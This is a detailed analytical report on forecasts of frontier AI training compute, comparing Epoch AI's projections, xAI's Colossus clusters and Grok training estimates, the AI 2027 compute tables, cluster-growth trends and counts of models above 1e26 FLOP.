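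The equal split is also uncertain. Epoch AI noted that inference could dominate if labs run out of ways to save on it, and that labs can't foresee demand perfectly. Aschenbrenner expected inference to take a large majority of GPUs as AI products grew. He said Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters and used the vast majority for inference. If most of a lab's chips serve users, the 80% is too high by a factor of at least 1.6.

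Even if the 80% is right, it also has to cover experiments, smaller models and repeated runs, yet Epoch AI gave all of it to the largest run. It argued that a company can put most of its chips into training when a large run begins and use them for inference later. That is physically possible, so the assumption is reasonable for a ceiling, but it is a much weaker guide to what a lab will do.

### Power as the tighter limit

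Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1's training run, which used 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected the power needed for a run of a given size to fall by a factor of 24 by 2030, because chips would do four times as much computation per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. The larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 gigawatts.

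Epoch AI thought one campus might have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A run spread across several sites could use more power. Epoch AI projected 90 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States by 2030, of which 60 would go to uses other than AI. The largest company might put 26% of the remaining 30 gigawatts, or about 8 gigawatts, into one run. Allowing for uncertainty, the range for such a run was 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

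Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. Training data and communication delays inside the cluster seemed less likely to limit them. Multiplying Llama 3.1's compute by 4.1 each year for six years also gives 2e29 FLOP, so the existing trend could continue until then. Epoch AI was estimating an upper limit and did not forecast that the trend would continue.

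### The run that the chips of 2024 would permit

Only one of the study's ceilings applies to a single early year: the 6e27 FLOP that the H100s of 2024 would permit. Epoch AI took the upper estimate of two million H100s but did not put them all into one run. A footnote gives a single lab a quarter of them:

500,000 H100s × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% utilization × six months = 6.3e27 FLOP

The 6e27 therefore already allows for the chips that go to other companies and to inference. Multiplying it by the lab share and the training share again would give 5e26 to 2e27, but would count the same deductions twice. The shares should be applied to the two million chips. Epoch AI didn't publish the resulting ranges, which follow from its shares and 40% utilization:

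| | 10% lab share | 40% lab share |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the run, with 80% for training | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| FP8, six months | 2e27 FLOP | 8e27 FLOP |
| 16-bit, three months | 5e26 FLOP | 2e27 FLOP |

The bottom row gives 5e26 to 2e27 without double counting, because halving both the speed and the duration happens to have the same effect as taking a quarter. If developers kept training in 16-bit arithmetic for about three months, as they had for GPT-4 and Llama 3, this is the better range to compare with the runs that followed. If they moved to FP8 and six-month runs, the higher range applies. The choice of row changes the prediction by a factor of four, regardless of the number of chips.

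Probably nobody could have reached 6e27 with these chips. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per H100, the 500,000 GPUs would need 850 megawatts, more than a quarter of North America's entire AI data center capacity at the end of 2023. The one-quarter share of chips used in the calculation was also based on Google's share of all AI chips. Most of Google's chips were TPUs, while the calculation uses H100s, which Epoch AI thought Google was unlikely to use for its largest run. Even with the 160,000 H100s in the lowest case, a lab would have had to train across several sites, because the largest site in Epoch AI's record had 100,000 at the end of 2024.

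Patel and Nishball's ceiling for one cluster, 6e26 FLOP, was a tenth of Epoch AI's. Both assumed FP8, but Epoch AI's ceiling was higher because it assumed five times as many GPUs running for nearly twice as long, at slightly higher utilization.

Since the chips would arrive throughout 2024, a six-month training run using all of them could not finish before mid-2025. The 6e27 figure should therefore be compared with models trained in 2025 or later.

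Two of Epoch AI's assumptions could prove too high or too low by the end of 2026. Starting from two million H100s in 2024, its growth rates for production and chip speed imply that Nvidia would make chips equivalent to roughly 7 to 17 million H100s in 2026. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year from Llama 3.1, the largest run would be about 6e26 FLOP in mid-2026 and 1e27 by December. Epoch AI later expected slower growth, arguing in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that larger data centers take longer to build.

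## xAI's Colossus: how fast a cluster was built and what it trained

xAI built Colossus much faster than companies usually build data centers of that size. Epoch AI put the typical lead time for a site with hundreds of thousands of GPUs at one to two years. xAI had first tried to arrange computing power from Oracle for training its Grok 3 model, then decided to build its own cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company heard that the job would take 24 months and finished it in 122 days.

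### From a disused factory to 200,000 GPUs

Outside evidence roughly supports xAI's figure of 122 days. xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, dates the first construction there to April 24, 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 H100s were running on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, 131 days after construction began. The two counts agree if xAI counted from early May, and the company dates its groundbreaking to May.

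Some accounts say the full cluster was running earlier. BigDATAwire (2025) wrote that xAI first activated the cluster in July 2024 with 100,000 GPUs. If Epoch AI is right that only a quarter of the GPUs were running in mid-August, the July date can only refer to the first part of the cluster.

Installing the first chips took little of this time. According to Lockwood, Nvidia counted 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Most of the work was preparing the building, its cooling and its power supply.

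xAI also claims to have doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. Together the two stages would make 214 days, but xAI itself gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, so the 92 days must leave out about two months. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. This date depends largely on what Musk and xAI said at the time, so it is a weaker check than the one on the first stage. For a forecaster, 276 days is the more useful figure.

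### Chips with power and chips without

The factory's grid connection supplied 8 megawatts, according to the encyclopedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 GPUs and their servers needed 139 megawatts, so the connection could have powered fewer than 6,000 GPUs.

xAI made up the difference with gas. Mobile generators arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the two sites' power supply. A substation began delivering 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025, when the site already had 200,000 GPUs that needed 278 megawatts. Aerial photographs from that April showed 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. Cleanview gives 15 as the number originally permitted.

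Without the turbines, the first 100,000 GPUs would have had to wait for that substation, and Colossus would have taken about a year to build, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's usual range. Generating its own power saved xAI about eight months. Reusing an existing building saved more time, although no source gives a figure for that.

Even after the grid connection, the number of GPUs installed could differ from the number running. xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in July 2025, which brought the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents. In September, satellite images showed that workers had removed some of the chillers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of running capacity to 209,000, a drop that a count of purchased chips would not have shown. Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November, when it expected another substation to begin supplying the building.

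### What Colossus trained

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July, each took about 5e26 FLOP to train. That is about 1.5 times the 3.4e26 FLOP that 100,000 H100s perform in 100 days of 16-bit training. xAI published no total for either model, so outsiders have to estimate it from the size of the cluster, the time available and xAI's own comparisons between its models. These estimates could be off by as much as the difference between 5e26 and 3.4e26.

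The construction dates provide a rough test of the 5e26 FLOP figure for Grok 3. Between September 2, 2024 and February 17, 2025, the first 100,000 GPUs could have performed at most 5.7e26 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 5e26 would have used 87% of that, leaving little for experiments or post-training. The figure is more plausible if some of the second 100,000 GPUs were running before February, or if xAI trained partly in FP8.

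xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being at the scale of pretraining, which would make it about half of the model's total training compute. This is hard to reconcile with equal totals for Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the two had base models of the same size. If Grok 4 used about as much compute for pretraining as Grok 3, and the same amount again for reinforcement learning, its total should be nearly twice Grok 3's. In that case, either Grok 3 used about 2.5e26 FLOP or Grok 4 used about 1e27.

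A third possibility is that xAI compared chip time, not operations. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which usually gives lower utilization than pretraining. The same chip time would therefore mean fewer operations than in pretraining.

Despite this uncertainty, the simple calculation was close. If Grok 3 used between 2.5e26 and 5e26 FLOP, the prediction of 3.4e26 was 0.7 to 1.4 times the actual amount. For Llama 3, the calculation from chip supply was about eight times too high. The comparison favors Colossus because its calculation started from a known cluster and didn't have to predict which company would get the chips.

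An estimate based on the world's chip supply is also about right, but only because two errors cancel. With Epoch AI's lowest lab share, 10%, the two million H100s of 2024 allow a three-month run of 5e26 FLOP on 160,000 GPUs. At the end of 2024 Colossus had 100,000 GPUs, or 5% of the supply, and would have needed almost five months for the same run. The estimate therefore assumes 1.6 times as many GPUs as Colossus had and about 0.6 times the training time it needed. xAI reached 10% in February 2025, too late for most of Grok 3's training.

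### One dominant cluster and the run share

Grok 3 probably took a larger share of its developer's chips than Llama 3 did. The estimates of Grok 3's training compute, 2.5e26 and 5e26 FLOP, are 44% and 87% of what the first 100,000 GPUs could have done before the release. Llama 3 used at most 10% of the H100s that Meta reportedly received in 2023. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Grok 3's measure chip time at a single site and Llama 3's counts GPUs across a company, but that difference in method can't explain the whole gap.

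xAI had most of its chips in one place, which helped because a single run could use nearly all of them. It also had less other work for its chips than Meta, which had to rank posts and run its other products. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) found that xAI had almost no meaningful revenue from outside Musk's own companies as late as September 2025. A new lab with few customers can use nearly all its chips for one model, whether or not it has a dominant cluster.

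The share may already have been falling by the time of Grok 4. Between February and July 2025, 200,000 H100s could have performed about 9.6e26 FLOP at 40% utilization. If half of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP was reinforcement learning in those months, that training needed only about a quarter of that capacity, or about half at 20% utilization.

### Colossus 2

xAI started on a second site in Memphis less than two weeks after Colossus reached 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues date xAI's purchase of the main building, a million-square-foot warehouse, to March 7.

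SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, states that the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online in 91 days. Epoch AI estimates that it began operating around October 19, 2025, 226 days after xAI bought the site, so SpaceX must have started counting much later. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, but they were measuring cooling equipment. In early September the site had enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, but several of its turbines were not yet fully connected.

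Epoch AI estimates the site's growth as follows:

| Date | Chips added | Total H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | third building | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

The GB200 and GB300 are newer Nvidia chips, each counted here as about 2.5 H100s. The June figure is the least certain of the first three. SpaceX had announced that expansion in its filing, and Epoch AI judged from satellite images that the site had enough cooling and generating capacity for it. The images don't show how many chips are inside. Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, although its figures were within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could compare them with other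 data.

With that caveat, xAI met the main expectations for 2026. Ontiveros and colleagues had expected the site to be training large models early in the year. Epoch AI had projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for July, and its revised timeline moves that date to June.

Other claims exceeded what had been built at the site. Cleanview reported roughly 550,000 GPUs there in the spring of 2026, while Epoch AI counted 220,000 in April and 440,000 in June. SpaceX wrote in its June filing that it had built the first coherent gigawatt-scale training cluster, but in the same filing it gave about 1.0 gigawatt for both Colossus sites combined.

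In May 2026 Colossus 2 still had no power from the grid. Cleanview counted 59 turbines, with about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, at a former power plant that xAI had bought just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July, 69 turbines were running, according to Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026), which cites Scientific American. On December 1, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the campus had connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand. That figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for June.

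A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center in a comparison of computing capacity. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists it second by electrical power, with 946 megawatts against 1,037 for the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle.

### Tenants, and the wait for Grok 5

xAI no longer uses most of the chips it owns. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about 325,000 GPUs in total, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic put Colossus 1 at more than 220,000 GPUs, which leaves about 105,000 at the newer site. Google agreed to rent the equivalent of 110,000 more, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish Mash of GPUs*. Because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Google's share presumably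 comes from Colossus 2.

Together the two tenants have contracts for about 435,000 GPUs. Epoch AI counts around 670,000 at the two sites, so about 65% of the chips are contracted to xAI's competitors. xAI also supplies Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and the AI developer Reflection. Digital Citizen's *SpaceX Expands Its AI Compute Business With New Colossus 2 Deal* lists Reflection's share as unspecified. A forecaster who estimated xAI's share of lab compute from the chips it owns would now be almost three times too high, or more.

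Wccftech attributes the lease of Colossus 1 to its mix of H100s, H200s and newer chips, which makes it less attractive for training. Within a single run, faster chips have to wait for slower ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. A mixed site can therefore be less useful for a single run than its total H100-equivalents suggest.

xAI has also split the capacity it kept among several models. Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. An equal split of the site's 556,000 H100-equivalents would have given each model about 80,000, probably fewer than Grok 3 had. The largest models surely got more than that, but xAI could no longer have been giving nearly all its capacity to one run, as it may have done in late 2024.

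Grok 5 shows how far a training run can lag behind its cluster. In November 2025 Musk described a model with 6 trillion parameters, twice the size of Grok 4's base, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX wrote in June that the model was training at Colossus 2. Musk suggested in November that it might need another two or three months, and in early December it was still unreleased, according to 凤凰网. xAI's engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference.

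xAI finished smaller models in the meantime. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that the company had completed one with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its production model at the time. Grok 4.6 followed in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Parameter counts alone aren't enough to determine how much compute these models took.

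Based on the June estimate of its size, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 3.8e27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. That is almost eight times Grok 4's estimated training compute, and no Grok model released by early December is known to have used close to that much.

### Whether construction time limits growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that lead times, meaning the time from planning an AI project to deploying the finished model, would slow the growth of computing power. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs adds about half a year, building a $3 billion data center adds one to two years, and building one that costs $10 billion to $30 billion adds two to three years. A new chip factory takes four or five years. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, but it said the effect might be as small as four months.

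The delay matters because investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that longer waits would push back a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to around 2035. This argument applies to a lab's total stock of chips, and Epoch AI thought that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their compute.

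xAI was clearly faster than these lead times. Its first 100,000 GPUs cost about $5.3 billion by Epoch AI's estimate and were running in just over four months. Colossus 2 reached an estimated $35.8 billion of equipment and buildings less than 16 months after the land clearing. Other gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

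But xAI's record also fits the claim that bigger projects take longer. Colossus took 131 days to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 took 472 days to reach 11 times as many. The difference of 341 days is close to Epoch AI's figure of one extra year for each tenfold increase in size. Two sites are too few to establish a rule, especially since xAI opened the second in stages and could use each stage as soon as it was ready. Still, they suggest that xAI started with a shorter lead time than other companies, but that its lead time still grew with project size.

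The increase looks larger when measured to the release of a model. Grok 3 came out ten months after work began on Colossus, while Grok 5 had still not appeared more than 21 months after work began on Colossus 2. The time for Colossus 2 is shorter if xAI trained any of the smaller Grok models there. But construction was no longer the main delay by late 2026, because the site had been running chips for over a year.

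xAI's spending provides less evidence for Epoch AI's point about cautious investors, perhaps because Musk's backers are more patient than most. Capital expenditure on AI rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, when the AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. xAI also began Colossus 2 before it could have learned much about what Grok 3 would earn.

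Other companies could copy some of xAI's methods. Empty factories and warehouses are common enough. But SpaceX wrote that both sites came online almost entirely on power generated there, and the turbines for that are harder to find in large numbers. Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, one of the companies that rent them out. If several labs had wanted to do the same in 2025, some would have had to wait for turbines.

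The method also depended on regulators. Mississippi treated trailer-mounted turbines as exempt from permits for up to a year. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases its count of 59 on regulators' emails. Environmental groups argued that federal law covers trailer-mounted turbines and sued in April 2026. A company that expects to lose such a case can't plan on building at this speed. When the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sought an emergency order to shut down the turbines, xAI answered that its data centers could not function without them.

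A forecast that assumed the usual build time of one to two years, counting from April 2024, would have put xAI's first 100,000 GPUs between spring 2025 and spring 2026, which is 8 to 20 months too late. A forecast of the size of the world's largest site would have been much less wrong. According to Epoch AI, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, already had an estimated 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and New Carlisle overtook Colossus in June 2025 with 300,000. Without Colossus, the largest site would have been 20% smaller in September 2024 and at most 60% smaller in spring 2025.

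## The 2025 forecasts: AI 2027, cluster trends and Abilene

In April and May 2025, shortly after Colossus reached 200,000 GPUs, five publications estimated how far AI training would grow. Dean started from world chip production, as Epoch AI had in 2024. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the growth of past clusters. Vladimir Nesov, writing on an online forum, started from the chips planned for a single site in Abilene, Texas. The other two estimated how many large models developers would release.

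### From chip production to Agent-1

Dean wrote the most complete of these forecasts, with dated numbers for every step from chip production to the finished model. His production table includes these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, in H100-sized units | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Speed per unit (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
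| H100-equivalents made | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| H100-equivalents available at year-end | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The third row is roughly the product of the first two. The last row adds up each year's production and subtracts old chips, which Dean assumed would last about four years.

The table assumes that the number of chips grows by a factor of 1.65 a year and their efficiency by 1.35, so the world's stock of computing power grows by about 2.25 a year. Like Epoch AI, Dean identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks. He expected TSMC to beat its own plans and double its packaging capacity each year, but he divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package. He thought the supply of processors wouldn't be a limit before 2028, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

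Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2024. He projected that the leading AI company's share would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, to 20% by the end of 2027, as the top labs used their revenue to buy chips that smaller buyers could no longer afford. Because the total stock of chips would also grow, the leading company's compute would increase by a factor of 3.4 each year.

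The scenario's fictional leading company trains a series of models called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Dean gave the first three these sizes:

| Model | Training period | World stock | Lab share | Share used for training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1e27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4e27 FLOP |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2e28 FLOP |

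The first three numbers in each row give only a quantity of chips. To get the total for Agent-1, one also needs the speed of an H100, the length of the training period and a utilization:

18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100-equivalents

648,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 243 days × 30% = 4.1e27 FLOP

The run table doesn't list utilization. Dean used 30% in his table of how the company divides its compute and 40% in a chart of its total compute. The 30% figure fits the run table better because it reproduces the listed sizes of Agent-1 and Agent-2 after rounding, though it gives 1.5e27 for Agent-0 instead of 1e27. At 40%, Agent-0 would be 2e27 and Agent-1 would be 5.4e27.

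The 30% is an average, because Dean assumed 35% utilization for pretraining and 20% for later training. His totals include both phases. For 2025 he split the training chips equally between them, so about 2.4e27 of Agent-1's 4e27 FLOP would be pretraining.

### Where the run table is weakest

Dean called his sections on production and on who uses the chips informed forecasts that don't depend on the AI 2027 scenario, but he described the section on how a lab divides its compute as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The run table combines all three sections, so its figures for world stock and lab share have better support than its 40% figure for training.

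The scenario matters little for the first two models, Agent-0 and Agent-1, because Dean kept the training share at 40% through 2026. He lowered it only in 2027, when he assumed AI systems would be doing much of the company's research and using a growing share of its chips for experiments. The weaker assumption for the first two models is that each gets all of the company's training compute for eight months.

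His account of OpenAI in 2024 doesn't support that assumption. He estimated that the company devoted 40% of 250,000 H100s to training over the year, or 1.2 million H100-months. But the work he described was one pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on another 100,000 for two and a half months. Together these used 650,000 H100-months, just over half of the training budget.

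Agent-1 would also have had to train at more than one site. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had 490,000 H100-equivalents at the end of February 2026, when Agent-1's training ends in the scenario. Dean expected labs to try to spread their largest runs over two or three data centers, but the run table has no separate limit for cluster size, unlike his account of OpenAI in 2024.

### How the scenario's authors graded it

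*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, but that compute growth was mostly on pace. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute. The 65% figure gives each category equal weight, and the average rises to 75% if each prediction counts equally, which suggests that the compute predictions did better than most of the others.

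The possible exception was the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had yet done a larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were extremely uncertain because labs disclose so little about training compute.

If their guess is right, the run table was far too high. Nesov put GPT-4.5's pretraining at about 3e26 FLOP, which would make the table's figure for Agent-1's pretraining 8 times too large and its figure for total training compute 13 times too large, though the second comparison ignores whatever compute OpenAI used for later training. The forecast of the world's chip stock can't explain the error, since Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025 and Dean had forecast 18 million for the end of the year.

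The error most likely comes from assuming that one model gets the whole training budget, since the lab's total compute doesn't explain it either. Dean projected that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't publish a corrected run table with their grades, but they wrote that they expected training compute to grow more slowly. That is one reason they pushed back the scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. The scenario had put takeoff in 2027, but if progress continued at the pace they had measured, it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

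### Extrapolating from past clusters

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 AI clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and news reports, then checked each candidate by hand. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. It has better coverage of the clusters most relevant to this report, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

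To measure growth at the top, they fitted trends to the 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from more chips and half from faster chips. Power doubled each year and hardware cost grew by 1.9. Continuing these trends from Colossus gives the following projections for the leading cluster:

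| | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 500,000 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 800,000 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 million | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

This kind of calculation doesn't need separate estimates of packaging capacity or lab share, because whatever limited clusters in the past, including money and construction time, already affects the trend. But the projection can then exceed what suppliers can deliver, so Pilz and colleagues had to check that separately. They estimated that manufacturers would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, and that the leading cluster would need between 1% and 27% of them. They also thought companies could raise the $200 billion. The 9 gigawatts of power seemed much harder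 to get, because that is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected companies to spread training over several sites instead.

A supply chain calculation has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a guess about who will buy the chips. Dean makes that guess explicit as a growing lab share, so anyone can replace it with a better number later. A trend doesn't separate that share from the chip supply, so if clusters grow faster than projected, we can't tell from the trend alone whether chips were more plentiful or one company bought more of them.

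The projection for June 2026 was too low. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites lists 760,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's Prometheus site in late May, which makes the overshoot factor 0.66. If Colossus 2 reached its estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June, the factor is 0.45. In that case, Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips, each as fast as 2.5 H100s, while the projection implied 300,000 chips, each as fast as 1.7 H100s. The projection was then about a third too low for both the number of chips and the speed of each chip.

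Two choices account for some of this. The table's figure for June 2026 is Colossus's size in March 2025 with one year of growth applied, although the dates are 15 months apart. Pilz and colleagues also used the growth rate for all leading clusters, although they had found that company-owned clusters grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year. Using that rate for the full 15 months would have given about 690,000 H100-equivalents, close to the figure for Prometheus.

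Pilz and colleagues compared past training runs with past clusters but didn't forecast future runs. They calculated the cluster speed that each of the largest runs had needed, assuming 40% utilization. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times that speed. Number formats may account for up to a factor of two, because they rated each cluster at its fastest format even if the run used a slower one. Correcting for this would still leave a gap of about a factor of five.

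The share of a cluster assumed to go to one run therefore matters more than the error in cluster size. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the 500,000 H100-equivalents projected for June 2026 could perform 1.7e27 FLOP in 100 days. A run that used a tenth of the cluster would reach 1.7e26. Grok 3 was much closer to the first case, as it probably used about half or more of the computation Colossus could have performed before the model's release.

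### Counting models above 1e26 FLOP

Some regulations apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and a US framework for AI exports, issued in January 2025, used 1e26. To estimate how many models such rules would cover, forecasters have to divide the world's training compute among models of different sizes. Dean's run table does not include this step.

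In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) averaged Dean's growth rate of 3.4x a year with the 6.3x they found in Epoch AI's database of notable models, giving Dean's figure three times the weight. The result was 4.1x a year. They also adopted his 40% share of compute for training in 2025 and 2026. They assumed that the year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the compute for all released models. GPT-3 had used 46% in 2020, and the largest model in their 2022 data used 15%.

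The rest goes to smaller models, following a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of the compute, and those in the next tier, 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest, get about 9%. The simulation draws models at random from each tier until it has used up that tier's compute. Kumar and Manning repeated this 1,000 times to get a range of counts.

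Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead with a company's spending on the cluster for the year's largest training run. That spending grows about threefold a year, to $200 billion in 2030. The method multiplies it by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of the run to get the size of the largest run. It then spreads the year's other notable models below that run, following the distribution since 2010. Chip supply and power are used only as a final check, which led Epoch AI to cut its 2030 spending figure from $300 billion because a cluster that large would have required too much power.

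The two methods gave similar counts of models above 1e26 FLOP at first:

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |

Epoch AI's other scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 models by the end of 2026. It counts only models with a new pretraining run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share one, count as a single model. Both studies drew on the same database, so the agreement between their medians is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their intervals, but they had set the method's parameters using data from those years.

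Kumar and Manning borrowed Dean's growth rate, but their forecasts for the largest models are much lower than his. Dean projected that one lab would reach 1e27 FLOP by May 2025 and 2e28 by March 2027. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals include no model above 1e27 by the end of 2025 and none above 1e28 by the end of 2027.

The difference comes mainly from the starting point. In the database, the 2023 models used a total of 1.35e26 FLOP. Growing 4.1-fold a year, that total reaches about 9e27 FLOP in 2026. If the largest model gets around 16% of the total, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, it uses about 1.5e27 FLOP. Dean started from chips and estimated that OpenAI used about 1e27 FLOP for training in 2024 alone.

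Little of the world's AI compute seems to have gone into released models. By Dean's estimates, the world had about 3 million H100-equivalents on average in 2023. At 30% utilization, they could have performed 2.8e28 FLOP, about 200 times the database's total for that year. The database leaves out many models, and the chips also served users, ranked posts and ran experiments. Even so, the gap is very large, and a forecast that starts from chips has to account for it, while one that starts from released models already reflects it.

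### Nesov's estimate for Abilene

A forecaster can skip both world supply and lab share by starting from a site under construction. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, did this for Abilene, which the developer Crusoe was building for OpenAI's Stargate data center project. He expected 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there in 2026. Each performs about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of about 1.1e21. With his usual assumptions of 40% utilization and three and a half months of training, the calculation is:

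1.1e21 FLOP/s × 40% × 106 days = 4e27 FLOP

The result is sensitive to the chip count and duration. A run on 500,000 chips would reach 5e27 in 116 days, while a run on 400,000 would take 145 days.

This is the same total as Dean's for Agent-1, but for a different run. Nesov's forecast assumed about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at one site, running for three and a half months on pretraining alone. Dean's assumed 648,000 running for eight months, including reinforcement learning, and finishing in February 2026. Abilene did not have enough capacity for Nesov's run by that date. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 250,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 and 510,000 in May, and projected 1 million for November, so a run on the full site could not have finished before 2027.

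Starting from a site removes two uncertain steps, since the builder's plans indicate how many chips there will be and who will use them. The forecaster still has to estimate what share of those chips one training run will use. Nesov assumed that OpenAI would use every chip at the site for one model, so his figure is the largest pretraining run the site would permit.

He also used the Abilene site to estimate growth in cluster speed. GPT-4's cluster of about 24,000 A100s had a speed of 7.2e18 FLOP/s in 2022, so Abilene would be roughly 160 times as fast four years later. This is growth of 3.55 times a year, close to Dean's 3.4. A commenter on the post also got 3.4 from the supply side, by multiplying the same growth rates Dean used for chip efficiency, chip production and the share of chips in one run.

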